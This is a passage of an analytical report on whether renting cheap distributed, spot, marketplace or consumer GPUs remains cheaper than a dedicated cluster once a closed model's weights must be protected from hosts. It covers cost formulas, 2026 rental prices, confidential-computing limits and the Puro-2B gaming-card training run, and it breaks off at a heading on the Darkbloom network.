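# Whether cheap distributed compute stays cheaper once a closed AI model must be protected

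## The cost comparison and the terms it needs

Distributed training means training one AI model on computers in several places that exchange results over a network. Developers of large models have mostly trained in a single data center. But many GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) are in small data centers and private homes, and their owners often rent them out for less. A developer who keeps a model closed, so that customers can use it but never hold a copy, has to protect it on these machines because their owners could copy whatever runs on them. Protection slows the work down and rules out some of the cheapest machines. The cost comparison depends on whether the lower rental price makes up for both effects.

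### Why the GPUs usually sit together

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, divides each step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and produces outputs. The backward pass computes the gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error. An update then adjusts the weights using the gradients. A large training run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

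The usual measure of a training run's size is total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H100, the NVIDIA data-center GPU commonly used for comparison, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so it would need about 16,000 years to complete that run. An H100 also has too little memory to train a large model alone. It holds 80 gigabytes, while a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and related values, according to Hugging Face.

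The work has to run on many GPUs, which must exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Before every update, the groups must combine their gradients to keep the copies identical. The gradients contain as many numbers as the model has weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long these exchanges would take for a model like DeepSeek-v3, with 671 billion weights and about 235,000 updates. Over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

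A training run can be spread over long distances with little loss of speed if the links between sites are fast enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a run across 23 company-built sites, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber, that loses at most about 5% of its speed. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the sites. Each link in that model carries 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times as much as the home connection. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power for it, because a long network adds points of failure and engineering work.

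A developer without special links between machines can use low-communication training, in which machines work separately for many steps between exchanges. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often cut synchronization by a factor of as much as 500. They also distinguish "distributed" training, where one organization coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training, where a community supplies the computers and nobody is in charge. A closed developer who rents from strangers falls between the two, because it coordinates the training centrally but uses machines that belong to others.

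### What a host can see

A host is whoever owns or operates a remote machine that runs part of the training. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor normally has to work on decrypted data. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that a cloud provider can therefore read the memory of a customer's virtual machine without any restriction unless there is further protection.

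For a training job, that memory contains nearly everything of value. It holds the batches of training data as they arrive, the code, and, under data parallelism, a complete copy of the weights. A competent reader could learn the model's design and training method from the code. A host can copy all this without interrupting the job, so the developer may never notice.

Open-weight projects can tolerate a host copying the model partway through training, because the copy is an unfinished version of weights they intend to publish anyway. They still have to guard against hosts who send back false results, but this is a problem of integrity rather than secrecy.

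A closed developer is seriously harmed if someone else obtains the full set of weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic reason, which is that anyone with the weights can capture the model's value without going through those who paid for it. In the paper's setting, only the weights must be protected, and the code and data may be public. A developer who also wants to hide data and methods has a harder task.

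### Cheap machines and means of protection

A spot price is the price of renting spare GPU capacity that the seller may take back at short notice. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* advertises discounts of up to 91% off the standard price, but the machines have no service guarantee and, by default, get about 30 seconds to shut down.

A consumer GPU is a graphics card for gaming or home computers. It costs much less than a data-center GPU, but it has less memory and usually communicates with other GPUs only over an ordinary internet connection.

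A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that data stay encrypted in memory and the hardware decrypts them only for computation. Running a workload inside TEEs is called confidential computing. NVIDIA, which sells the H100, presents it as a built-in feature of that chip that protects both data and AI models.

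Sources disagree about how well a TEE protects against the machine's owner. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, lists the infrastructure owner among the parties a TEE may have to keep out in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It says the technology addresses simple physical attacks, such as plugging a hostile device into a port, and excludes only sophisticated ones. ANSSI finds that hardware vendors exclude all physical attacks from their security targets, and it advises users not to rely on the technology when the provider may be hostile. That warning is especially important here because a host who keeps the GPU on their own premises has unrestricted physical access to it. ANSSI also notes that processor makers now restrict these features to server hardware, which makes it harder to use home computers.

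Attestation is a signed hardware report that lets a remote party check what a machine is running before sending it any secrets. The developer sends a fresh challenge, and the host's hardware measures the software on the machine and signs the measurements together with the challenge. The developer checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values, and only then releases the keys to the weights and data.

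Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer do any calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it, so the developer does not have to trust the host's hardware to keep the secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates the speed of homomorphic encryption as "Low", against "High-Medium" for a TEE, and notes that the encryption does not hide the code.

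Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares and distributes them among several computers, which calculate on them together. No computer learns the secret unless enough operators collude. But the computers may have to exchange a lot of data, and remote hosts have slow connections. Long and colleagues consider this general kind of cryptographic protection impractical at scale because it requires too much computation, communication, or both.

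### The effective price

What a developer pays for is finished training, and GPU-hours are only a means to it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. At $2 per hour for each H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.6 million at 35% utilization and about $3.7 million at 15%.

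The comparison between remote hosts and a cluster follows from this formula. If both do the same job, the FLOP cancel out, and what remains is the price of computing power divided by the share of it that does useful work. Let p_d be the distributed price and p_c the price in the dedicated cluster, both per unit of peak computing power. Then:

effective distributed price = p_d / (e_sync × e_conf × e_avail)

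Synchronization efficiency, e_sync, is the share of computing that produces useful training, relative to a single cluster, after losses from waiting, compression and infrequent updates. It has to include lost learning as well as lost time. Epoch AI calculates that going from one group of machines to eight under a common low-communication method is equivalent to dividing computing power by 1.5, which alone would put e_sync at about 0.67.

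Confidentiality efficiency, e_conf, is the speed with protection on divided by the speed with it off, on the same hardware. It measures only the slowdown, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) that a host can break into may have the same e_conf as one that keeps the host out.

The last factor, e_avail, accounts for interruptions. It too is relative to the cluster, since dedicated clusters also break down. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs in which only 77.0% of the time went into steps kept in the final model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives higher figures for other clusters. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, but more than 90% of the time was still effective. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Remote hosts that were productive 85.5% of the time would have an e_avail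 of 0.95 against a cluster at 90%, and 1.11 against the Beam run's 77.0%.

The developer's own cluster also needs guards, access controls and staff vetting, so it costs p_c × (1 + s), where s is the extra spending on security as a fraction of the cluster price, p_c. Distributed compute is cheaper if its effective price is lower than that. If s = 0, this means the product of the three efficiencies must exceed the price ratio, p_d / p_c.

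The following illustration assumes that remote GPUs cost half as much as the cluster's and that e_avail is 0.95. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Illustrative case | e_sync | e_conf | Product with e_avail = 0.95 | Effective price (cluster = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest losses, TEE | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.669 | about 0.75 |
| Poor synchronization, TEE | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.309 | about 1.62 |
| Modest synchronization loss, very slow cryptography | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.00076 | over 650 |

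In the top row, the discount shrinks from 50% to 25%. The remaining discount is less secure than it looks, because protection can change p_d as well as the efficiencies. If only server-grade machines qualify, the developer loses the cheapest offers, and distributed compute is no longer cheaper once the price ratio rises above 0.67.

In the middle row, half-price GPUs end up 62% more expensive than the cluster. To break even with the other inputs unchanged, either e_sync would have to reach about 0.60 or security would have to add 62% to the cluster's cost. No plausible value of s makes the bottom row break even. A protection method that runs a thousand times slower would cost more than the cluster even if the hosts charged one percent of the cluster price.

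### Double counting and unequal chips

The formula multiplies its factors, so counting a loss twice can badly distort the result. This is an easy mistake to make because published efficiency figures overlap. A training speed averaged over a whole run, including stoppages, already reflects the interruptions, so dividing by e_avail would count them again. With a productive share of 77%, that mistake would inflate the effective price by 30%. The boundaries between measures are also unclear. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an overhead in its 21.9-day run that was counted in average utilization instead of the share of productive time.

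Hugging Face distinguishes hardware utilization, which counts every operation the GPU performs, from model utilization, which excludes operations the GPU repeats to save memory. Only model utilization tracks training progress, and mixing the two would distort e_sync.

For spot machines, e_avail includes the work lost since the last saved copy, the paid time spent restarting, and the paid time other machines spent waiting. Counting the stopped hours themselves would be a similar error, because Google Cloud does not charge for a machine after it has taken it back and stopped it.

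Prices per GPU-hour are misleading when chips differ in speed. Suppose a consumer card rents for 40% of the price of a data-center GPU but has a quarter of its peak speed. Each unit of computing power then costs 1.6 times as much on the consumer card. The same problem affects comparisons across chip generations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so an old chip with a low hourly rate may not be cheaper per unit of computing power. We therefore define p_d and p_c as prices per unit of peak computing power, measured at the same numerical precision because many chips run faster on shorter numbers.

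The H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower links to other chips, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for it. Two chips with the same price per unit of peak speed can therefore deliver different amounts of training. This difference must be counted only once, in the efficiencies.

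## What the same GPU costs from different sellers in 2026

Both prices in the price ratio depend heavily on the seller, even for identical chips. Public data are most plentiful for three NVIDIA data-center GPUs: the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and the B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak speed.

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft. Specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", mainly rent out GPUs. Both sell capacity on demand, meaning by the hour with no commitment, and charge less under contracts lasting months or years. Many also offer spot prices. On a peer-to-peer marketplace such as Vast.ai, independent hosts set their own prices. All prices below are in US dollars per GPU-hour and date from 2026 unless another year is given.

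### Prices by channel

Hyperscalers charge the most. In June the on-demand list price of an H100 was $6.88 at AWS, $10.98 at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft's Azure, according to GPUPriceBook (2026), an anonymous price tracker. Specialists charge far less. Nebius, one of the larger ones, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks 75 providers of all kinds, reports a median on-demand price of $3.92 in November.

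A developer that commits for a year pays much less than that. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys buyers and sellers. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the middle half of one-year H100 contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 per GPU-hour in April, usually with a quarter paid in advance. Prices for longer contracts are mostly private. The nearest public figures come from China, where SMM (2026), a price-reporting service, put four-to-five-year contracts for an eight-GPU H100 server at 75,000 to 76,000 yuan a month in August. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is just under $2 per GPU-hour.

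Spot discounts vary widely. Spheron (2026), which sells GPU time, advertised H100s on 28 November at $2.65 on demand and $2.20 on spot, a discount of 17%. Its discount on the B200 was 53%. Sarı compares spot and on-demand prices for the same chip at the same provider and finds a typical discount of about 46%, both for the group that includes the H100 and H200 and for the newest chips. Google Cloud advertises a discount of 91%, about twice the typical figure.

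Marketplaces have the lowest prices. In June the median H100 on Vast.ai cost about $1.93 an hour on demand and $0.95 if the host could interrupt it, according to GPUPriceBook's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026). Sarı's November median for Lium, another marketplace, was $1.79. Consumer cards rent for under a dollar but are much slower.

The fullest comparison for the H200 and B200 comes from CCIR, a little-known index that sorts offers by what they include, regardless of seller. Each of its April figures is based on only three to nine offers.

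| Channel | H100 | H200 | B200 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, on demand | $6.88–12.29, June, GPUPriceBook | $13.78 at Azure, November, Sarı | $8.60, April, CCIR | Sellers' list prices |
| Specialist, on demand (Nebius) | $4.50, October, Asianet Newsable | $5.40, October, Asianet Newsable | $8.50, October, Asianet Newsable | Seller's list price |
| One-year contract | $2.10–2.70, April, SemiAnalysis | – | – | Survey |
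| Contract of four to five years, China | about $1.95, August, SMM | about $3.40, October, SMM | – | Market reports and offers |
| Spot | $2.20, November, Spheron | about $2.50, November, estimated from Sarı | $5.25, November, Spheron | Seller's list price; H200 estimated |
| Marketplace | $1.79 at Lium, November, Sarı | $3.44, April, CCIR | $3.77, April, CCIR | Listings; CCIR includes interruptible offers |

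Ratios between prices in this table mix months and methods, a problem that CCIR's own data avoids. In CCIR's April figures, marketplace and interruptible offers cost 41% of the hyperscale price for the H100, 48% for the H200 and 44% for the B200. They cost 75%, 72% and 57% of the dedicated-cluster price, respectively. The H100 saving therefore falls from 59% to 25% when the baseline changes from hyperscale to dedicated clusters.

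### What the higher price includes

Hyperscalers sell H100s in complete eight-GPU machines, and the price includes processors, memory and support. A good cluster also has fast links between machines and staff who notice failures quickly. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) adds up these items along with the cost of storage, setup, debugging and downtime. Experienced operators reported keeping 2–6% of their machines idle as spares. Without a spare, a training job may have to wait hours or days for a repair.

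In SemiAnalysis' model, a top-rated provider costs 5–15% less in total than a middling one for large training jobs at the same GPU price. The difference almost disappears for single-machine jobs that tolerate faults. Nebius helped pay for this modelling and benefits from the results. Its *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* describes three workloads that it commissioned SemiAnalysis to model, and Nebius was the cheapest provider for each.

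Large blocks of connected GPUs also carry a premium. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes Elon Musk as saying in December that prices were rising significantly for large blocks with high-quality networking, and falling for blocks below about 5,000 GPUs "where network speed is not very important". Musk gave no price figures, and his company SpaceX rents GPUs out and wants to rent more. But the pattern makes sense, since a buyer who needs thousands of connected GPUs has few sellers to choose from.

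A distributed run gives up most of this. Low-communication training needs little bandwidth between sites, so the run can use small, scattered blocks of GPUs. On spot or marketplace machines, it also has no guaranteed availability and little of the support. It still needs fast links inside each machine, and its operator still pays for storage. Some clouds also charge for data that leaves their network, and the operator can't avoid that charge because the run regularly sends weight updates between sites.

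Physical security is harder to give up. When Musk asked for GPUs to run the Grok model, not train it, the conditions still included "good software and physical security". Scarcity has also made it less clear who the host is. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), some renters now divide up their clusters and sublet them. A closed developer that rents from such a seller has to worry about both the seller and the owner of the machines.

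### How prices moved during the year

One-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although until late 2025 most of the industry expected rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents, image and video generation and open models, while expensive memory chips delayed new servers. On-demand capacity was sold out from February. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none.

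Rents rose further in the spring. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May that the rent of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, had doubled since February. The H100's rent had risen 63% in a month, according to Ornn, a company that collects rental prices. By late October, rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and only 35% for the H100, according to Ornn data reported by Asianet Newsable. The H100's rent had probably fallen by then, undoing part of its spring increase.

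The older H100 was the better buy for raw computing power. On 28 November, an index of implied rental prices put the H100 at $2.95, the H200 at $6.88 and the B200 at $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Per unit of peak speed, the H200 cost 2.3 times as much as the H100, and the B200 about 1.4 times as much. Comparing remote H100s with a cluster of newer chips would therefore make distributed training look cheaper partly because H100s cost less for their speed, and a developer could get that saving by renting H100s in one place.

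Some prices began to fall in November. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* cites a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12, and was offering some 50,000 H200s at about $5 for delivery in early 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A summary of that article in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* quotes an unnamed executive who said multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. The head of Featherless AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, had just signed three- to five-year Blackwell contracts at up to 20% below October's average. These are individual reports from a market where most deals are private, and the index of implied prices still showed the B200's price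 rising in late November.

### Whether scarcity narrowed the gap

Scarcity narrowed the gap between contract and short-term rental prices. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite H100 price that blends listed prices with its contract survey. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite barely moved, from $2.84 to $2.80, while the price of a one-year contract rose from 60% of the composite to 84%. The discount for commitment shrank from 40% to 16%, so a developer signing a new contract had much less of an advantage over buyers who rented by the hour.

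The effect on the cheapest channels is harder to establish, because none of these sources follows every channel through the year. Spot capacity at hyperscalers was not cheap in early 2026, when customers were competing to pay AWS $14 for an interruptible B200. On the marketplaces, supply seems to have fallen before prices rose. Thunder Compute, a competing seller, counted nine verified H100 hosts a day on Vast.ai in August and between zero and two in November. Lium's price of $1.79 in the same month suggests that cheap offers still existed. But a training run that needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs could not count on finding them at that price, and its own demand would push the price up.

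So scarcity raised contract prices and left fewer of the cheapest offers. Before counting any losses from distribution or protection, it made marketplace GPUs more attractive to a developer that had to sign a new contract. In June, Vast.ai's price of $1.93 was 0.80 times the midpoint of April's one-year contracts. But it was 1.14 times the $1.70 rate of a developer that had signed in October 2025, so the marketplace was more expensive for that developer even before those losses.

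### Why price trackers disagree

H100 prices in November ranged from $1.79 at Lium to $15.12, more than eight times as much, at the most expensive provider in Thunder Compute's survey. Most of that difference is because the providers sell different services. The trackers' average H100 prices for October and November are much closer together but still range from about $2.70 to $4.20.

Published H100 prices differ partly because some trackers record what sellers ask and others record what buyers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the two for mid-October. An index of completed rentals at specialist clouds, which gives larger deals more weight, stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. Sarı's index also uses posted prices. It leaves out negotiated contracts and gives each provider equal weight,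 however much it sells.

Posted prices can also be too low. For the H200, Sarı's November median of $4.61 was well below the $6.88 in the index of implied prices. SemiAnalysis points out that providers change their posted prices only occasionally, often after the contract market has moved. When GPUs are scarce, a low posted price may be for a machine that nobody can rent. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings. GPUPriceBook wrote in June that renting an H100 had never been cheaper, a month after Ornn's data had shown the 63% jump.

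Trackers also differ in what they count as the same product and in how they combine prices. Sarı groups together versions of a chip that have different connections, even though the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot is slower than the version built for large clusters. In its composite, SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight than marketplaces, rejects implausible price jumps, and carries old prices forward for a limited time when a source stops reporting. SemiAnalysis's contract survey reports a range for one contract length, so it is more useful than the composite for estimating p_c.

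Financial firms now have a reason to agree on a standard GPU rental price. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME would list futures on H100 and B200 rents. In December the price-reporting agency Platts began to publish daily price assessments for four NVIDIA chips, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service. These assessments are close to what a distributed developer needs, but the prices go to subscribers, and the announcement by Platts's owner, S&P Global Energy, contains no dollar figures. According to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, Platts averages data from specialist clouds and so far covers only short-term rental. The assessments may therefore reveal little about prices on marketplaces or under long contracts.

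### A range for the price ratio

The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of tracker. For a developer that trains large models continuously, the right baseline is its own long-term cost. SemiAnalysis finds that AI labs dominate the market for four-to-five-year contracts, and these contracts often cover tens of thousands of GPUs. A developer that owns its cluster may have even lower costs. Sellers of cheap GPU time like to compare themselves with hyperscaler list prices, and Vast.ai's H100 in June was 84% cheaper than Azure's, but a developer that trains continuously would not pay Azure's hourly list price.

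| Cheap offer | Baseline | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Vast.ai on demand, $1.93 (June) | Azure on demand, $12.29 (June) | 0.16 |
| H100, Vast.ai on demand, $1.93 (June) | One-year contract, $2.40 (April midpoint) | 0.80 |
| H100, Vast.ai interruptible, $0.95 (June) | One-year contract, $2.40 (April midpoint) | 0.40 |
| H100, Lium on demand, $1.79 (November) | Median reserved price, $3.26 (November) | 0.55 |
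| H100, Spheron spot, $2.20 (November) | Median reserved price, $3.26 (November) | 0.67 |
| Newest chips, typical spot discount of 46% (November) | B300 reserved, 46% below on demand (November) | about 1.0 |

The reserved prices are Sarı's medians of posted rates for contracts of various lengths. A large developer would probably negotiate lower prices, which would raise the ratios. The last row is the roughest estimate because it applies a discount for a whole group of chips to the B300, a more recent relative of the B200, and because the spot and reserved prices come from different sets of providers. Still, it suggests that on the newest chips, a long commitment saves about as much as accepting interruptions and also guarantees capacity.

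A defensible range for the ratio in late 2026 is 0.55 to 1.0, with a central value of about 0.7 for the H100 and H200. Ratios near 0.4 occur only for small numbers of interruptible machines. The range is a judgment based on limited data, and it would rise if multi-year rents fell further. It excludes any surcharge for GPUs with protection switched on.

The earlier illustration therefore favored distributed compute by assuming half-price GPUs. If those GPUs instead cost 70% as much as the cluster's, the modest losses in that illustration would make distributed compute about 5% more expensive than the cluster, before counting any extra spending on the cluster's security.

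## Consumer hardware: Puro-2B and the Darkbloom network

Two projects from 2026 provide evidence on how cheap consumer machines are and how well a developer could protect a model on them. A university group trained the language model Puro-2B on a cluster of gaming cards, and the Darkbloom network sells access to AI models running on its members' Macs.

### Training Puro-2B

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 2 billion weights from scratch on RTX 5090s, a gaming card from NVIDIA. Training the best version on about 1.4 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) took 22,514 GPU-hours over 17.6 days and cost about $6,900, at $0.31 per GPU-hour. A shorter run of 14,262 GPU-hours cost about $4,400 and produced a model that slightly outscored Qwen2-1.5B, an older open model, on the average of 15 benchmarks. The paper's full title gives the budget as $5,090, a play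 on the card's name.

Luo and colleagues calculated the $0.31 rate by spreading the cost of their own hardware and electricity over five years, not from rental prices, and an investment firm supplied some of the GPUs. The rate is still realistic for China, where SMM found RTX 5090 servers renting for 11,500 to 12,000 yuan a month in July, or about $0.30 per GPU-hour if each server holds eight cards. The total leaves out data preparation, failed runs, preliminary experiments, storage, networking and the researchers' time.

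Luo and colleagues chose the card after comparing peak speed per dollar. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second.

| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Peak 16-bit speed, TFLOP/s | Peak FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.79 | 312 | 0.63 × 10^18 |
| H200 | $4.00 | 989.5 | 0.89 × 10^18 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.89 | 503.8 | 0.96 × 10^18 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.31 | 209.5 | 2.43 × 10^18 |

By this measure, the RTX 5090 provides 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as the H200. But the comparison is between an owner's five-year cost and August rental prices on a public platform, so part of the gap comes from the difference between owning and renting.

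Puro-2B shows that cheap chips can train a small model, but its chips were in a single cluster and were not protected. Each server held eight cards, and a 400-gigabit InfiniBand network, a type built for data centers, connected the servers. That is more than 6,000 times as fast as a 60-megabit home upload. The first phase used 24 cards and the second used 96. Even on this network, the measured speed per card fell from 238 to 192 TFLOP/s as the cluster grew, partly because combining the gradients took up more of each step. The group also published the weights, so it didn't need to hide them from a host. The run was small, at roughly 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about one thirty-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

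### The halved tensor-core speed

Tensor cores are the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply matrices. They multiply pairs of low-precision numbers and add the products to a running total. Training software usually keeps that total in a 32-bit format (FP32) because a 16-bit total would lose many small contributions to rounding.

Using 32-bit totals halves the speed of gaming cards. NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090 at 419 TFLOP/s with 16-bit totals and 209.5 with 32-bit totals, and the older RTX 4090 at 330.3 and 165.2. Luo and colleagues call the limit artificial, and the specifications support them. The RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with the same chip design, reaches 503.8 TFLOP/s with 32-bit totals, 2.4 times the speed of the RTX 5090. Extra circuits can explain only a little of this difference, since the complete chip has just 13% more processing units than the RTX 5090 uses.

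A price comparison for training should use the RTX 4090's lower 16-bit speed, about 165 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's highest 16-bit figure, 660.6 TFLOP/s, is four times that because it is for calculations that keep totals in 16-bit precision and use matrices in which half the numbers are zero.

### Price per unit of computing power in China

Chinese quotes allow a comparison within one market. In September, SMM reported a cloud platform's price of 1.92 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* gives an October offer of 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour for 128 H100 servers on a five-year contract, which the parties had not yet signed. Dividing each price by the chip's peak 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals gives the cost of 1,000 TFLOP/s for an hour:

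| Offer | Yuan per GPU-hour | Peak TFLOP/s | Yuan per 1,000 TFLOP/s for an hour | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, five-year contract, October | 14.58 | 989.5 | 14.7 | 1 |
| RTX 4090, hourly, September | 1.92 | 165.2 | 11.6 | 0.79 |
| RTX 5090, monthly server rental, July | 2.00–2.08 | 209.5 | 9.5–9.9 | 0.65–0.67 |

An RTX 4090 costs 87% less per hour than an H100, but only 21% less per unit of computing power. An RTX 5090 costs about a third less per unit. These savings correspond to price ratios of 0.79 and about 0.67, which fall within the range of 0.55 to 1.0 for data-center GPUs from cheap sellers, so gaming cards do not offer a much larger discount.

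A customer can stop renting the RTX 4090 at any time, while the H100 customer commits for five years. An H100 on equally flexible terms would cost more, which would make the gaming card look better. The effect is small for a one-year commitment, because October's one-year quote of 87,000 yuan per server lowers the RTX 4090's ratio only to 0.76. The difference in timing has the opposite effect, because long H100 contracts cost about 10% less in August. At that price, the ratio would be about 0.88 for the RTX 4090 and 0.72 to 0.75 for the RTX 5090.

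SMM also found a university charging 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, which would lower the ratio to 0.49, but it warns against comparing this with market prices because universities have different costs and subsidies. The market quotes are also only offers, since SMM (2026) defines its hourly RTX 4090 price as what sellers advertise, not what customers pay. A large buyer might not find the cards at all, because SMM reported in July that large RTX 4090 clusters were out of stock.

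### Memory, links and power

An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, an RTX 5090 has 32 and an H100 has 80. Hugging Face's estimate for a model with 70 billion weights comes to 16 bytes per weight. That model would need 14 H100s, 35 RTX 5090s or 47 RTX 4090s, before counting the intermediate results of each step. At the same rate, Puro-2B would fill an RTX 5090. Luo and colleagues split each copy of Puro-2B across two cards, and later four, and they expect memory to become a bottleneck for larger models.

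Splitting a model across cards makes the links between them more important, and those links are slow on gaming cards. An H200 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other cards over NVIDIA's NVLink, while an RTX 5090 is limited to about 128 gigabytes per second through an ordinary expansion slot. The standard driver also blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, as confirmed in a reply to *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The data have to pass through the server's main memory.

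Luo and colleagues got around this with a modified driver, which raised the one-way speed from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. Another modification more than doubled the speed at which 24 cards in three servers combined their gradients. They do not disclose how the second modification works because of NVIDIA's licence terms. A developer renting from strangers could hardly rely on every host to make such changes.

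Upload speed is a much tighter limit between homes. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-v3, scaled down to a model of Puro-2B's size, implies that one full exchange would take about 35 minutes over a 60-megabit upload. The run made about 220,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take around 15 years. Low-communication training could shorten this to about 11 days if it cut the exchanges by a factor of 500, the best reduction that Kryś and colleagues commonly found. That makes home training of a 2-billion-weight model conceivable, although the calculation ignores any learning lost through infrequent exchanges. A much larger model would not fit on one home machine, so the developer would have to split it among hosts, as the company Pluralis proposes.

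Gaming cards also use much more electricity for the same work. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts and an H200 up to 700, but the H200 is almost five times as fast, so the gaming card needs nearly four times the power per unit of peak speed. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* puts the cost of running an RTX 4090 around the clock at $40 to $50 a month, or 6 to 7 cents an hour. A home host would lose money by charging less than that, which is about a fifth of the Chinese rental price.

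### No confidential computing on GeForce cards

*Supported Platforms* lists the hardware that NVIDIA supports for one form of confidential computing. The list includes the H100, H200, B200 and the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, but none of NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. A supported GPU also needs particular server processors from AMD or Intel, so installing one in an ordinary home computer would not be enough.

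NVIDIA's marketing is less clear. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms as supporting the feature, and the RTX 5090 is a Blackwell card. But a Blackwell chip does not guarantee support. A reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, states that NVIDIA's small Blackwell desktop computer lacks the feature.

The most similar GPU to the RTX 5090 that supports hardware protection is the RTX PRO 6000 server edition, for which NVIDIA (2025) added protection support in August 2025. Each protected virtual machine can use only one of these GPUs, which has 96 gigabytes of memory. That limits training to about 6 billion weights at 16 bytes each, before counting intermediate results. At the prices Luo and colleagues used, which do not specify the edition, a unit of peak computing power costs 2.5 times as much on the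 RTX PRO 6000 as on the RTX 5090. Part of that difference again comes from comparing a rental price with an owner's cost. Still, a developer that requires hardware protection cannot get the RTX 5090's lower price, even before counting any slowdown from protection.

Licence terms are a further obstacle. NVIDIA's driver licence of February 2025 permits GeForce software only on GeForce hardware that the user owns, and excludes data-center deployment. A separate clause forbids commercial hosting with the software unless the licence expressly allows it. Read literally, these terms prohibit both filling a data center with gaming cards and renting out a single card from home. Luo and colleagues blame them for the lack of a widely available public rental market for the RTX 5090. The Chinese offers suggest the terms do not stop the trade everywhere, but a large company that relied on such suppliers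 for training would be taking a legal risk.

### Darkbloom and the price of inference

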